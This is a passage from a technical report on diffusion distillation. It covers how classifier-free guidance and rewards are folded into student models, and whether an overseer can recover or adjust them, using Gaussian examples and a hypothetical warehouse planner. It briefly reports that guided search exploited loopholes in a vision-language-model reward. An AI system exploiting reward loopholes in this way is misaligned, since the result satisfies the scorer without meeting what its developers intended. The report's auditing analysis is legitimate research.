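Jin and colleagues checked this on one-dimensional data with two clusters and a linear reward, and the samples closely matched the predicted distributions. This is a fairly easy test, because with a linear reward and a single Gaussian cluster, the two scores differ by the same constant everywhere at a given noise level, and mixing them is exact.

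A curved reward brings back the mismatch between CFG and the tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example, let the base model be N(0, 2) and the reward −(1 − x/2)² with α = 1, so that the trained model is N(1, 1). A deterministic sampler then gives:

| w | Effective α | Tilted distribution, mean and variance | Mixed scores, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 0.56 and 1.41 |
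| 1 | 1 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 and 0.25 |

Mixing exaggerates the change in both directions. A user who asks for half the reward gets somewhat less than half, and one who asks for triple the reward gets much more than triple. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that real training may not reach the tilted distribution. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method used to train several of their models, isn't designed to reach it.

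The control still works in practice. One of their models is a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that GRPO trained to write legible text in pictures. Changing w gave these results:

| w | Accuracy of the text | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 |
| 1.0 (trained model) | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

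The training made the pictures less attractive, and a user can now choose how much of that loss to accept. Accuracy does not increase in proportion to w, since w = 0.4 already gives 71% of the improvement.

Most of the other experiments tested whether raising w above 1 improved results. The GenEval score rose from 93.2 at w = 1 to 94.4 at w = 1.4. Images at w = 1.4 also scored higher on PickScore than the trained model's images in 75% of comparisons. PickScore is a model of human preference, so this shows a higher reward but not necessarily better pictures. Increasing w eventually stops helping. For a model trained to make images that compress badly, the compression measure rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3.

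An overseer will usually care more about values of w below 1, but there is less evidence for that range. Most of it comes from the table above and the compression experiments, in which w = 0.4 lowered the measure from 1.35 to 1.14. Setting w below 1 is still the most direct way to weaken an absorbed reward. It doesn't require the reward model, and w = 0 removes the reward completely.

The method runs both networks at every step, which doubles the computation, and also the memory unless the trained part is a small adapter. If both networks use CFG, each step takes four passes. Both must make the same kind of prediction, so a few-step student shouldn't be mixed with its many-step teacher. It is better to mix it with a few-step student distilled without a reward, such as the frozen eight-step student that Jacq and colleagues keep from before their reward phase.

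### New rewards on few-step models

Reward guidance usually scores a prediction of the finished sample, but early in sampling that prediction is a blurred average of many possible images, which a reward model can't score accurately. A flow map predicts a sharp image in one evaluation because it jumps to the end of a single path. Three recent methods use these sharp predictions to add new rewards to distilled models without retraining them.

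*Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo et al., 2025) introduces Flow Map Trajectory Tilting. Let t run from 0 for noise to 1 for a clean image, let X_t(x) be the clean image the flow map predicts from x at time t, and let r be the reward. At each step, the sampler adds t · ∇r(X_t(x)) to the score. This alone doesn't produce the tilted distribution, but Sabour and colleagues prove that weighting each sampling run by exp(A) corrects the error exactly, where A is the reward of the predicted images added up over the run. Their image experiments use search instead, generating many candidates at once and keeping those with the highest rewards.

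They distilled FLUX.1-dev into a four-step flow map, which took about four hours on eight graphics processors. The reward combined four models of human preference and prompt-following. On GenEval, the results include:

| Method | GenEval score | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.65 | 180 |
| Flow map without a reward | 0.62 | 16 |
| Flow map, best of several samples | 0.73 | 128 |
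| Trajectory tilting with the blurred prediction | 0.75 | 350 |
| Trajectory tilting with the flow map | 0.79 | 1,400 |

The added reward works, but the extra computation cancels the speedup from distillation. Picking the best of several samples gets about two thirds of the improvement with a tenth of the computation. Sabour and colleagues also found that the search could exploit loopholes when the reward came from a vision-language model answering a yes-or-no question, so the question had to be detailed.

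They suggest that earlier training limited the gains in this experiment. FLUX.1-dev had already been trained on human preferences, which makes it harder for similar rewards to change its output further. The effects of the old reward remain in the weights, and training with the new reward starts from there.

*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. A flow map predicts one ending for each noisy sample, but the soft value function depends on all the possible endings, so an estimate from a single ending can be badly wrong. The paper's first design, a Posterior Diamond Map, takes fresh noise as an additional input and draws a different possible ending each time. Several draws give an estimate of the soft value that approaches the exact value as the number of draws grows. This design needs its own distillation.

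Their second design works with existing flow maps. It adds a little noise to the current sample, jumps from there to a final sample, and repeats this with new noise. These final samples don't have quite the right distribution, so the method weights each one to correct for this. For large images, the full weights were hard to balance numerically, so Holderrieth and colleagues kept only the part that depends on the reward. The guarantee of an exact result doesn't cover this simplified version.

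The second design raised the GenEval score of SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image model, from 0.70 to 0.83, but increased the time per image from 0.2 to 10 seconds. Picking the best of many SANA-Sprint samples reached 0.79 in 15 seconds. On a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, the second design raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79 and the time from 11 to 483 seconds. Holderrieth and colleagues also ran their version of Sabour's guidance on the flow map without a large search. It reached 0.74 in 46 seconds, which may be a better tradeoff between score and time.

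Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, aim for speed. Their Flow Map Reward Guidance steers a single sample, and they report results that match or beat other methods with as few as three network evaluations. They give up the tilted distribution as the target. Instead, they look for the smallest push u_t along the path that achieves a high reward at the end, by minimising

∫ ‖u_t‖² / (2λ) dt − r(x_1),

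where x_1 is the finished sample and λ is the guidance strength. The exact solution depends on where the guided path will end, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues replace that endpoint with the unguided flow map's prediction. They prove that this approximation is accurate for small λ, and that for any λ it gives the best push if the sampler may push only at the current moment.

Greedy guidance at every moment reduces variety. Huang and colleagues calculated the effect for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. When the data has variance 1 and λ = 0.5, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5, the exact solution of their own problem has 0.15, and the greedy method has 0.04. Stopping the guidance early restores much of the variety. In their Gaussian example, guiding only the first 30% of the path brought the variance close to that of the tilted distribution. A user who adjusts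 λ therefore also has to choose when to stop the guidance.

All three methods add a reward to what the student learned during distillation, and setting the new reward's strength to zero returns the distilled student unchanged. Adding a reward is sometimes enough to get the desired behavior. In the invented warehouse example, the developer distilled the planner with a collision penalty of k = 500 and α = 10, but the operator wanted k = 2,000. Adding a reward of −1,500 times the probability of a collision, with the same α, raises the total penalty to 2,000. If the sampling were exact, the planner would choose routes as if the developer had trained it with the higher penalty. The operator would need a collision estimator and a student that works as a flow map, but not the old return model.

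Weakening an absorbed reward this way is harder. The overseer would have to subtract the old reward, which requires having the old reward model and knowing how strongly training built that reward in. For methods like VIDD and reward-guided consistency distillation, the overseer can't determine that strength from the developer's own settings. The three papers test their methods on images and other standard generation tasks, so applying them to a planner is also an extrapolation.

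### Policies that keep the scale from the start

For planners and robot policies, a developer can keep the guidance scale adjustable by not merging the guidance into the weights. Frans and colleagues did this with CFGRL in their 2025 paper "Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator". Jin and colleagues describe CFGRL as concurrent work that also manipulates scores at inference, but only on simple tasks and for policies learned from recorded behaviour.

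The warehouse robot could use such a design. The developer has inspectors label each recorded trip as acceptable or not, and trains one diffusion planner that receives the label in most examples and an empty placeholder in the rest. Suppose the recorded trips use both routes equally often, and inspectors accept 40% of trips on the short route and 80% on the long one. Sampling from p(τ) · p(acceptable|τ)^w, with the label set to "acceptable", sends the robot down the short route on 50% of trips at w = 0, 33% at w = 1 and 11% at w = 3. The operator can change w before every trip, although CFG would only approximate these percentages.

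The guidance stays in the difference between two branches that the developer trained and kept, so there is no absorbed term to weaken. The planner therefore needs two passes per step.

A developer who needs a one-pass planner can still keep the reward weight adjustable by drawing it at random during training and giving it to the network as an input, as Meng and colleagues do with the guidance scale. In the warehouse example, the developer would train the planner on penalties from, say, 500 to 5,000. The operator could then adjust the penalty within that range but could not replace the collision estimator, because the student would have learned the estimator's mistakes at every value of k.

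## Whether the folded-in term can be recovered in principle

An overseer who has only the finished student may want to work out the strength and direction of the guidance it absorbed. These are identifiable if only one answer fits the available observations. It helps to check this before building a tool to recover them, because if several answers fit equally well, no tool can single out the right one without more information.

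The Gaussian example gives exact answers. As before, y follows N(0, 1), x given y follows N(y, 1), and the student has absorbed a scale of w = 3. The calculations assume a perfect student that outputs local predictions, so they don't apply directly to few-step students, whose outputs are jumps.

| What the overseer has | What this determines in the Gaussian example |
|---|---|
| The student, at zero noise | Neither w nor the branches |
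| The student, at several noise levels | That it contains guidance, and w if the data are known to be Gaussian |
| The student at two guidance scales | Both branches |
| The student and the base model | w |
| The student and the original posterior p(y given x) | The unconditional branch, and w with a little more work |

### The student alone

At zero noise, the student's score is −2x + 3y. This is also the ordinary conditional score of N(1.5y, 0.5), so an unguided model trained on data with that distribution would give identical predictions. Intermediate explanations fit as well:

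| Assumed scale w | Distribution of the training data, given y |
|---|---|
| 1 | N(1.5y, 0.5) |
| 2 | N(1.24y, 0.82) |
| 3 | N(y, 1) |

Every row produces −2x + 3y exactly. Generating samples doesn't help recover the folded-in term, because any collection of samples could have been the training data of an unguided model. A person who sees garish colours may suspect strong guidance only because they know what real photographs look like, which is knowledge about the base distribution.

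Predictions at other noise levels do help. When noise of variance t is added to a distribution without shrinking the data, its score must satisfy

∂s/∂t = ½ ∇(∇·s + ‖s‖²).

This is a form of the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density spreads as noise increases. Because of the squared term, a weighted sum of two solutions is generally not a solution. Zheng and Lan (2023), in *Characteristic Guidance*, show that CFG violates the equation for this reason and that the violation grows with the guidance scale. They use the equation to correct the guidance, but an overseer could also use it as a test. For the student at zero noise, the right side is 4x − 6y, but its prediction changes at the rate 2.5x − 3y, so no single data distribution could produce this student's predictions at all noise levels.

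The same mismatch appears at noise variance 1, where the student's score is 1.5y − 0.83x but an unguided model of N(1.5y, 0.5) would give y − 0.67x. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* notes that a distilled student inherits any systematic skew that guidance introduces, and in this example the skew is evidence that guidance was used.

If the overseer knows that the data are Gaussian, these two noise levels even determine w. Let v be the conditional variance and u the unconditional variance. The coefficient of y is proportional to 1/(v + t), and it falls from 3 to 1.5 as t rises from 0 to 1, so v = 1. The coefficient of x is then

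−w/(1 + t) + (w − 1)/(u + t),

which must equal −2 at t = 0 and −0.83 at t = 1. Only w = 3 and u = 2 satisfy both conditions. So the claim that a student alone cannot reveal its guidance scale is strictly true only at a single noise level. For images, however, nobody has a short formula with two unknown variances to fit, and an ordinary network's training errors also violate the equation.

A method for reward training suggests a more practical version of the test. In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) needed the score of a guided model's output distribution, so they generated guided samples, added noise to them, and trained a second network on the results. This network would learn the same predictions as the original model if that model were perfect and unguided, but its predictions differ from those of a guided model. In the Gaussian example, deterministic sampling from the student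 gives N(2y, 0.25), whose score at zero noise is 8y − 4x instead of the student's 3y − 2x.

When Liu and colleagues treated the predictions of a guided version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the score of its own samples, reward training collapsed. When they used the second network's estimate of the score instead, training kept improving. They didn't use the difference between the predictions and the estimate to detect guidance. An overseer who wanted to do that would first have to measure the difference in comparable unguided models, since imperfect training also creates one.

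### The student at two guidance scales

If the student takes the scale as an input, the overseer can query it twice at the same point. At w = 2 and w = 4, the student's scores are

2y − 1.5x and 4y − 2.5x.

The difference between the two scores, divided by the difference between their scales, is the guidance term y − x/2. Subtracting it once from the first score gives the conditional branch, y − x, and subtracting it twice gives the unconditional branch, −x/2. The overseer can therefore recover both branches even if w = 1 and w = 0 lie outside the student's training range, provided that the output is linear in w down to w = 0. A third setting inside the training range can test for curvature within that range.

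Extrapolation magnifies errors, especially when the two scales are close. With scales 2 and 4, the estimate of the unconditional branch is twice the prediction at scale 2 minus the prediction at scale 4. If each prediction is off by 0.01, the estimate can be off by up to 0.03. With scales 3.9 and 4.1, the same errors can shift it by up to 0.40. *DASH* (Al Shafi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a condition number, which compares how strongly the observations constrain the best- and worst-determined combinations of the two branches. It is 1 when both branches are observed directly, 152 for scales 1.5 and 5, and about 63,000 for scales 3.9 and 4.1.

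The labels on the scale must also be right. Suppose a developer uses the 1 + w convention, so that the settings "1" and "3" are really w = 2 and w = 4. An overseer who takes the labels literally will still find the correct guidance term, but will mistake the conditional prediction for the unconditional one. The overseer can detect the error because the supposed unconditional prediction changes with the prompt. To correct it, the overseer can move along the line through the two outputs until the prediction stops changing with the prompt, which happens only at the real w = 0. This corrects a shifted scale but not one whose units are also unknown.

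The reversal of FLUX.1-dev by nyanko7 uses predictions at many scales. If FLUX.1-dev's output is linear in the scale and the scales are labelled correctly, these predictions determine the two branches uniquely in principle, but a finite training run may not find them accurately.

### The student and the base model

With both branches of the base model, finding w is a division. Subtract the base's unconditional score from the student's, and compare the result with the base's guidance term:

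(−2x + 3y + x/2) / (y − x/2) = 3.

For an image, s_student − s_u and s_c − s_u are both long lists of numbers, so the overseer would choose the w that brings w(s_c − s_u) closest to s_student − s_u. Any remaining difference must come from training error, an absorbed reward or something else that CFG doesn't account for. If the best w changes with the noise level, the student may have learned from a teacher with a guidance schedule.

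The overseer needs only the base's conditional branch to recover w from the student, because the unconditional score is the same for every prompt. If the overseer changes the condition from y₁ to y₂ and keeps x fixed, the unconditional part cancels out of the change in the student's score. That change is three times the change in the base's score, so w is again 3. This method would suit a base model that was never trained on empty prompts.

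The problem is harder with only an unconditional branch. The overseer can compute s_student − s_u = 3y − 1.5x, which is w times the guidance term, but cannot separate the two factors using the value at any single point. A scale of 3 with a term of y − x/2 fits, and so does a scale of 2 with a term 1.5 times as large. The second explanation fails because the conditional distributions, mixed in the proportions of the labels, must add up to the unconditional distribution. A scale of 2 would imply that x given y follows N(1.2y, 0.8), and mixing over y would then give a variance of 2.24. The unconditional score −x/2 implies a variance of 2, which only w = 3 reproduces. For images, this check would require comparing whole distributions rather than just dividing one prediction by another.

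Published training settings can replace that check. Liu and colleagues describe Model Guidance, which builds guidance into the conditional branch during the original training and keeps an unconditional branch. If training converges, the training constant λ gives an effective scale of 1/(1 − λ). The sampler has no scale for a user to set to 1, but anyone who knows λ can compute the ordinary conditional prediction as (1 − λ) times the guided prediction plus λ times the unconditional one. With λ = 2/3 in the Gaussian example, this gives y − x, the correct conditional prediction.

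### The student and the original posterior over conditions

An overseer may have neither the base model nor a second scale, but know how likely each condition is for a given noisy image. Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024), in *No Training, No Problem*, prove a lemma that makes this useful. The unconditional score at a point is the average of the conditional scores there, with each condition weighted by its posterior probability:

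s_u(x) = E[s_c(x, y)], where y is drawn from p(y given x).

The proof starts from the unconditional density, p(x) = ∫ p(y) p(x|y) dy. Differentiating it with respect to x and dividing by p(x) turns the integrand into p(y|x) · ∇ log p(x|y).

Sadat and colleagues apply the lemma to ordinary conditional models. Its extension to a guided student is this report's own derivation. Averaging the guided score over the same posterior gives

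E[s_u + w(s_c − s_u)] = s_u + w(s_u − s_u) = s_u.

The guidance term averages to zero over p(y given x), so the student's average is the unconditional score for any w. In the Gaussian example, p(y given x) is N(x/2, 0.5), so −2x + 3y averages to −2x + 1.5x = −x/2, which is the unconditional score. This also holds at higher noise, where the guided field isn't the score of any noised data distribution. At noise variance 1, the posterior mean is x/3, and the student's average is 0.5x − 0.83x = −x/3, again the unconditional score.

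The posterior has to be the original one. If the overseer derives it by treating the student as an ordinary model of N(1.5y, 0.5), the mean of y given x becomes 1.5x/2.75. The average score is then −x/2.75, which is the unconditional score of the distribution the student appears to describe, not of the training data. An overseer who labels the student's own images and averages over those labels would make the same kind of mistake.

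Sadat and colleagues also calculate the error when the conditions come from some other distribution q. For an unguided model, the average is off by the gradient of KL(q ‖ p(y given x)). For a guided student, the same derivation gives an error w times as large. If the overseer draws y from its overall distribution, N(0, 1), the average is −x for the unguided model and −2x for the student, while the correct value is −x/2.

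Their own method does use the wrong distribution, because it replaces the empty prompt in CFG with a random condition unrelated to the image. It still scored an FID of 5.50 on DiT-XL/2, against 5.56 for ordinary CFG, and 20.05 on Stable Diffusion, against 20.13. The error is small at high noise, because a very noisy image contains little information about its label. But neither model had guidance distilled into it, so the results don't show that random prompts would recover a distilled student's missing branch equally well.

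Captioned training images provide the right posterior without an explicit formula. After adding noise to an image, its real caption is a draw from p(y given x). The overseer can run the student on many noisy images with their captions and train a second network, which doesn't receive the caption, to predict the student's output. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average over captions, which is s_u. (Training an ordinary unconditional model on the images would give the same answer, so this is mainly useful if the student's output is an easier target than random noise.)

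The captioned images can then determine w too. The mixture

β · s_student + (1 − β) · s_u = s_u + βw(s_c − s_u)

predicts the added noise best when it equals s_c, which happens at β = 1/w. This is the formula from guidance-free training, except that the student is now fixed and β is the only unknown. In the Gaussian example, the best β would be 1/3.

An overseer who has a formula for the posterior can skip that fit. The gradient of log p(y given x) with respect to x is y − x/2, which is the guidance term, and dividing 3y − 1.5x by it gives w = 3.

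### Cancelling errors in two-branch students

So far, the student has reproduced the teacher's guided prediction perfectly. A different problem arises when a student keeps separate conditional and unconditional branches but learns only from their combined output. It may match the teacher's guided prediction even though both branches are wrong.

Suppose that at some point the teacher's conditional prediction is 1.0 and its unconditional prediction is 0.4. At w = 3, the guided prediction is 0.4 + 3 · 0.6 = 2.2. A student whose branches both output 2.2 matches it perfectly, because the difference between them is zero. So does a student with branches of 1.4 and 1.0. The errors become visible when someone changes the scale:

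| | Conditional branch | Unconditional branch | Output at w = 1 | Output at w = 3 | Output at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Student, partly collapsed | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Student, fully collapsed | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The scale has no effect on the fully collapsed student. Al Shafi and colleagues show that the loss is the same for all of these rows. The two errors cancel whenever the conditional error is (w − 1)/w times the unconditional one, and in the table 0.4/0.6 and 1.2/1.8 both equal 2/3. Shifting both outputs in this ratio doesn't change the loss, even when the combined output is wrong. The proof covers only the two outputs at one input. Because the branches share their weights across all inputs, it doesn't show that a real network can drift this way freely.

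To see how far real students drift, Al Shafi and colleagues compressed a diffusion model with 35.8 million parameters into a student with 6.1 million. The student runs twice per step, as in ordinary CFG. The researchers compared several training signals on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The recovered gap is the average length of the student's guidance term divided by the teacher's, so 1 is ideal. The cosine compares the directions of the two terms.

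| What the student learns to match | Recovered gap, CIFAR-10 | Recovered gap, CIFAR-100 | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined output at w = 4 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 13.84 |
| Combined output, w random from 1.5 to 5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 13.67 |
| Conditional branch only | 0.09 | 0.08 | – | 22.31 |
| Difference between the branches | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 11.42 |
| Each branch separately (DASH) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 8.87 |
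| Real data, no teacher | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 20.47 |

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with a larger teacher and student, matching the combined output recovered 0.65 of the gap and DASH recovered 0.89.

The errors also have roughly the predicted proportions. If they cancel at w = 4, the ratio of their lengths should be 0.75, and the measured ratios were 0.77, 0.73 and 0.79 on the three datasets. These ratios don't show that the errors point in the same direction, but the students were also 34% to 40% of the way to full collapse when measured separately along the teacher's guidance term, which fits the shortened gaps.

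Cancelling errors can't explain all of the difference in image quality. Al Shafi and colleagues normally sampled with a guidance scale that rises from about 1 to 4, so a student trained only at w = 4 ran most of its steps at other scales. With a constant scale, DASH's advantage over the student trained on the combined output grew from 4.97 to 5.56 FID points. Errors that cancel at w = 4 don't affect the output at that scale, so unless the constant scale was far from 4, that student's combined prediction must also have been less accurate. DASH also includes a small loss on real data. Without it, the recovered gap is 0.88 and the FID is 10.54, so most of the improvement comes from training the branches separately.

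Training at several scales uniquely determines both branches in principle, as in the two-scale calculation, but the student in the random-scale row recovered only 0.75 of the gap. Al Shafi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to poor conditioning, with a condition number of about 304 for their range of scales.

Rescaling the student's guidance term, as in the previous section, wouldn't restore the teacher's, because a cosine of 0.71 means the student's term differs in direction as well as size.

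### When the cancellation does harm

*Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in full-size models. In on-policy distillation, the student generates partly denoised images, and the teacher makes its own prediction for each one. Both models keep two branches, but the usual loss compares only their combined predictions. Li and colleagues found that this loss works in one case but not in another.

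In the harmless case, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium specialised in writing legible text was the teacher for another copy of the model. Both models received the same prompt in the conditional branch and the same empty prompt in the unconditional branch. Both branch errors fell during training, although the loss did not require it. The student, trained at w = 4.5, also behaved much like its teacher at other scales. On 1,018 new prompts, text accuracy at w = 1 was 75.2% for the teacher and 73.9% for the student, and both reached about 94% at w = 4.5. The student's lower accuracy at w = 1 therefore comes from the teacher and is not a sign of cancelling errors.

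In the harmful case, the teacher also received a reference image that the student did not. The teacher, a version of FLUX.2 with 4 billion parameters, used the image in both its conditional branch and its unconditional branch, which has an empty prompt. The student therefore could not reproduce the teacher's unconditional prediction from its own input. During training, its conditional error fell while its unconditional error rose. At the training scale of w = 2, the errors partly cancelled. At w = 1, where the unconditional branch drops out, the example images were distorted and drifted from the reference style.

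The loss permits this pattern but may not cause it. Li and colleagues also trained a student on the conditional branch alone, and its unconditional error rose in the same way. The two branches share their weights, so training the student to imitate a picture that is given only to the teacher probably changes both. The combined loss also does not penalise the unconditional error as long as the conditional error compensates for it.

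The proposed remedy, Positive–Direction Matching, penalises the error in the conditional branch and the error in the difference between the branches. Both errors are zero only if each branch is correct. In the numerical example, the fully collapsed student has a conditional error of 1.2 and a difference error of 0.6, so its loss is no longer zero.

The clearest numbers come from a video model that animates people. The teacher received the desired pose for every frame, and the student received it for only four. Li and colleagues trained at w = 5 and then changed the scale. Joint error measures how far body joints are from their intended positions, and FVD is a video counterpart of FID. Lower is better for both.

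| Scale at inference | Joint error, combined loss | Joint error, separate losses | FVD, combined loss | FVD, separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 67 | 59 |
| 3 | 4.94 | 4.17 | 134 | 56 |
| 1 | 8.98 | 4.48 | 508 | 61 |

An overseer might see little wrong with the student trained on the combined loss when it runs at the training scale. Lowering the scale to see how it behaves without extra guidance would badly mislead them, because the distillation causes the poor video, not the unguided teacher. The separate losses avoid this, although the term for the difference contributes little at w = 5, where a student trained only on the conditional branch had a joint error of 4.24.

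Matching the combined output is a sensible goal for students that merge both branches into a single output and run once per step, such as those of Meng and colleagues or the latent consistency models. These students only have to learn the combined prediction, and they have no separate branches whose errors could cancel. The ambiguity arises only later, when someone tries to work out which branches the teacher had. Al Shafi and colleagues trained one such student for comparison and could not calculate a recovered gap for it, because it has no separate branches to measure. Matching the combined output is an incomplete goal if users will continue to change the student's scale.

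### Rewards with a known base model

For rewards, the corresponding question is what the student and the base model together determine. The answers here are this report's own derivation from the definition of the tilted distribution. If training succeeded exactly, the student samples p(x) · exp(r(x)/α)/C. Taking logarithms gives

r(x)/α = log p_student(x) − log p(x) + log C.

The overseer can therefore find r/α up to a constant. The scores at zero noise give the same information, since their difference is ∇r/α. In the earlier example with base N(0, 2) and trained model N(1, 1), the difference is 1 − x/2, so r/α must be −(1 − x/2)² plus a constant. The reward could have been −(1 − x/2)² with α = 1, or ten times that with α = 10. Both give the same trained model, so no experiment on the two models can tell them apart.

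The constant C can also differ from prompt to prompt. An overseer can therefore find out whether the reward favoured one picture of a dog over another for the same prompt, but not whether it scored dogs higher than cats when each prompt specified the animal.

Without the base model, even r/α cannot be determined, because the same student distribution could come from a strong reward on one base, a weak reward on another, or no reward on a third.

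Knowing r/α is enough to undo the reward, because that is exactly what has to be subtracted. It isn't enough to express the reward in practical units. The warehouse planner chose the short route on 74% of trips, when the recorded trips used both routes equally. This fixes the difference in return between the routes at 1.05α. The short route saves 20 seconds and adds 1.9 percentage points of collision risk, so

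(20 − 0.019k)/α = 1.05.

A penalty of k = 500 with α = 10 satisfies this, but k = 780 with α = 5 and k = 220 with α = 15 also approximately satisfy it. An operator who sees only the route frequencies therefore can't tell how many seconds of delay the planner would accept to avoid a collision. A third route with a different balance of time and risk would provide a second equation, and the two equations would determine k and α, but only because the operator already knows that travel time counts at one point per second and that nothing else matters.

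The calculation also depends on how the student absorbed the reward. A student may instead have learned to reproduce the samples of a reward-guided teacher, which only approximate the tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example with the reward at triple strength, deterministic sampling gives N(2, 0.25). Treating this as a tilted version of N(0, 2) gives a reward gradient of 8 − 3.5x, but the sampler added a gradient of 3 − 1.5x at zero noise. The recovered reward is more than twice as sharply curved as the real one and peaks at 2.29 instead of 2.

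Absorbed guidance can also look like an absorbed reward. The original student's score, −2x + 3y, differs from the conditional base's score, y − x, by 2y − x. This difference is both the CFG term at w = 3 and the gradient of the reward −2(y − x/2)². The two explanations are equivalent at zero noise, but at noise variance 1 exact reward training gives a score of y − 0.67x and CFG gives 1.5y − 0.83x. An overseer can therefore tell them apart by comparing the models at several noise levels, but only if the reward training came close to its target.

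### Total return and the reward of each step

Planners add another ambiguity, because individual rewards affect the sampling distribution only through their sum. A tilted planner samples whole trajectories τ in proportion to p(τ) · exp(R(τ)/α), where R(τ) is the total return. Step rewards of −30 and −40 therefore scale a plan's probability by the same factor as step rewards of −70 and 0.

So the warehouse robot's overseer can't tell when the planner's reward included the penalty for collision risk. The developer might have applied it at the entrance to the busy aisle, when the robot was closest to a person, or at the end of the trip. The planner would choose the same route in all three cases if the totals were equal.

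Assuming that the same function r(s, a) scores every state and action narrows the possibilities, because one function then has to fit the returns of many different plans. Some ambiguity remains, though. For any function φ of the robot's state, adding φ(next state) − φ(current state) to the reward of each step changes a plan's return by φ(final state) − φ(first state), because the intermediate terms cancel. If all plans under comparison start at the loading dock and end at the same shelf, this difference is the same for all of them, so the planner's behaviour doesn't change.

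The ambiguity matters when someone wants to reuse the recovered reward. An overseer can use the total reward to rank complete plans of the kind the planner was trained on. A per-step reward could also score half a plan or a trip to a different destination. But two per-step rewards that agree on every complete plan from dock to shelf can score these cases differently. To choose between them, the overseer needs plans with other start and end points, or the developer's definition of the reward.

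## Experiments that extract or locate the folded-in term

An overseer with the base model and a perfectly trained student could recover the reward r divided by α, up to a constant. Real networks make errors, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the reward an overseer can recover in practice. Nuti and colleagues developed the first method for recovering the reward in 2023. They compare a base model trained on ordinary behaviour with an expert model trained on high-reward behaviour, and fit a relative reward, the function that would make the base model sample like the expert if used to guide it.

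### The relative reward of two models

Each step of a stochastic sampler combines fresh noise with a move that depends on the score, called the drift. Suppose the base and the expert start from the same point and receive the same noise. Nuti and colleagues prove that the expert's drift minus the base's is the only correction to the base's drift that makes the base follow the expert's path at every moment.

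This correction works because it makes the two equations identical. To see that no other does, take any correction that gives the same path and subtract one equation from the other. The fresh noise cancels, which leaves the difference between the two corrections, added up along the path. That sum is zero at every moment, so the corrections agree everywhere on the path. The noise can carry the path into any region, so they agree everywhere. (The theorem assumes that neither drift changes infinitely fast from one point to the next.)

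Apart from a known factor, the difference between the drifts is the difference between the scores. If both scores are exact, it is the gradient of

ρ(x, t) = log p_expert,t(x) − log p_base,t(x) + constant,

which is therefore the relative reward. For an expert that samples the tilted distribution, ρ equals r/α at zero noise and the soft value function divided by α at higher noise levels, again up to a constant.

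The correction is unique only because it has to reproduce the whole denoising path. Many other corrections would make the base's final samples match the expert's while following a different path. The theorem does not cover a few-step student trained by distribution matching, because that student shares no denoising path with the base.

### Score differences that no reward can produce

As in CFG, the networks' outputs need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose the score difference at a point (a, b) is

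(1 − 0.5b, 0.5a).

The gradient of a reward function always adds up to zero around a closed loop, because the loop starts and ends at the same reward. Adding up this field once around the unit circle gives 3.14, so no reward function has it as a gradient. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the implied preferences between actions can then run in a circle, with action 1 better than action 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1.

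Nuti and colleagues handle this by projection. Among all gradient fields, they choose the one with the smallest squared distance from the score difference, and they prove that there is only one such field at each noise level. The proof requires the squared difference to have a finite integral over all space. Even the Gaussian example fails this condition, because its difference of 1 − x/2 grows without limit. The training loss avoids the problem by averaging over noisy samples x_t instead:

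L = E[ ‖∇ρ_θ(x_t, t) − (s_expert(x_t, t) − s_base(x_t, t))‖² ],

where ρ_θ is the reward network. Each training iteration runs as follows:

1. Take a recorded trajectory or image and add noise at a random level. Without a dataset, use intermediate samples from the two models' own sampling runs.
2. Run both models on the noisy sample and subtract their scores.
3. Compute the gradient of ρ_θ with respect to the noisy sample.
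4. Adjust θ to bring this gradient closer to the score difference.

The extraction uses no reward values, simulator or robot. But when the score difference is not a gradient, the extracted reward depends on which samples the auditor uses. In the two-dimensional example, the same two models give a reward that rises steadily to the right when the samples are spread evenly around (0, 0), and a flat reward when they are spread evenly around (0, 2).

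In practice, Nuti and colleagues matched the difference between the models' predictions of the next, less noisy sample, because this worked slightly better. This choice multiplies the target by a known factor that varies with the noise level. The factor matters little when a user will choose the guidance scale anyway, but an auditor who wants to know the strength of the reward has to divide out that factor.

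### Mazes, walking robots and safer images

The maze experiments test whether the method finds a known goal. In four mazes with different walls, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on routes between random points. They also trained eight experts per maze, each on routes to one fixed goal, and fitted a relative reward for each of the 32 experts five times, with different random seeds. The reward peaked within one grid cell of the true goal in 78% of the 160 cases, and the rate was about the same in simple and complex mazes. The main experiments used 10 million recorded moves, but with 10,000 the method still found the goal in 75% of 24 cases.

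They also trained new agents from scratch on the extracted reward and scored them with the true one:

| Maze | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the extracted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 92.9 | 76.5 |
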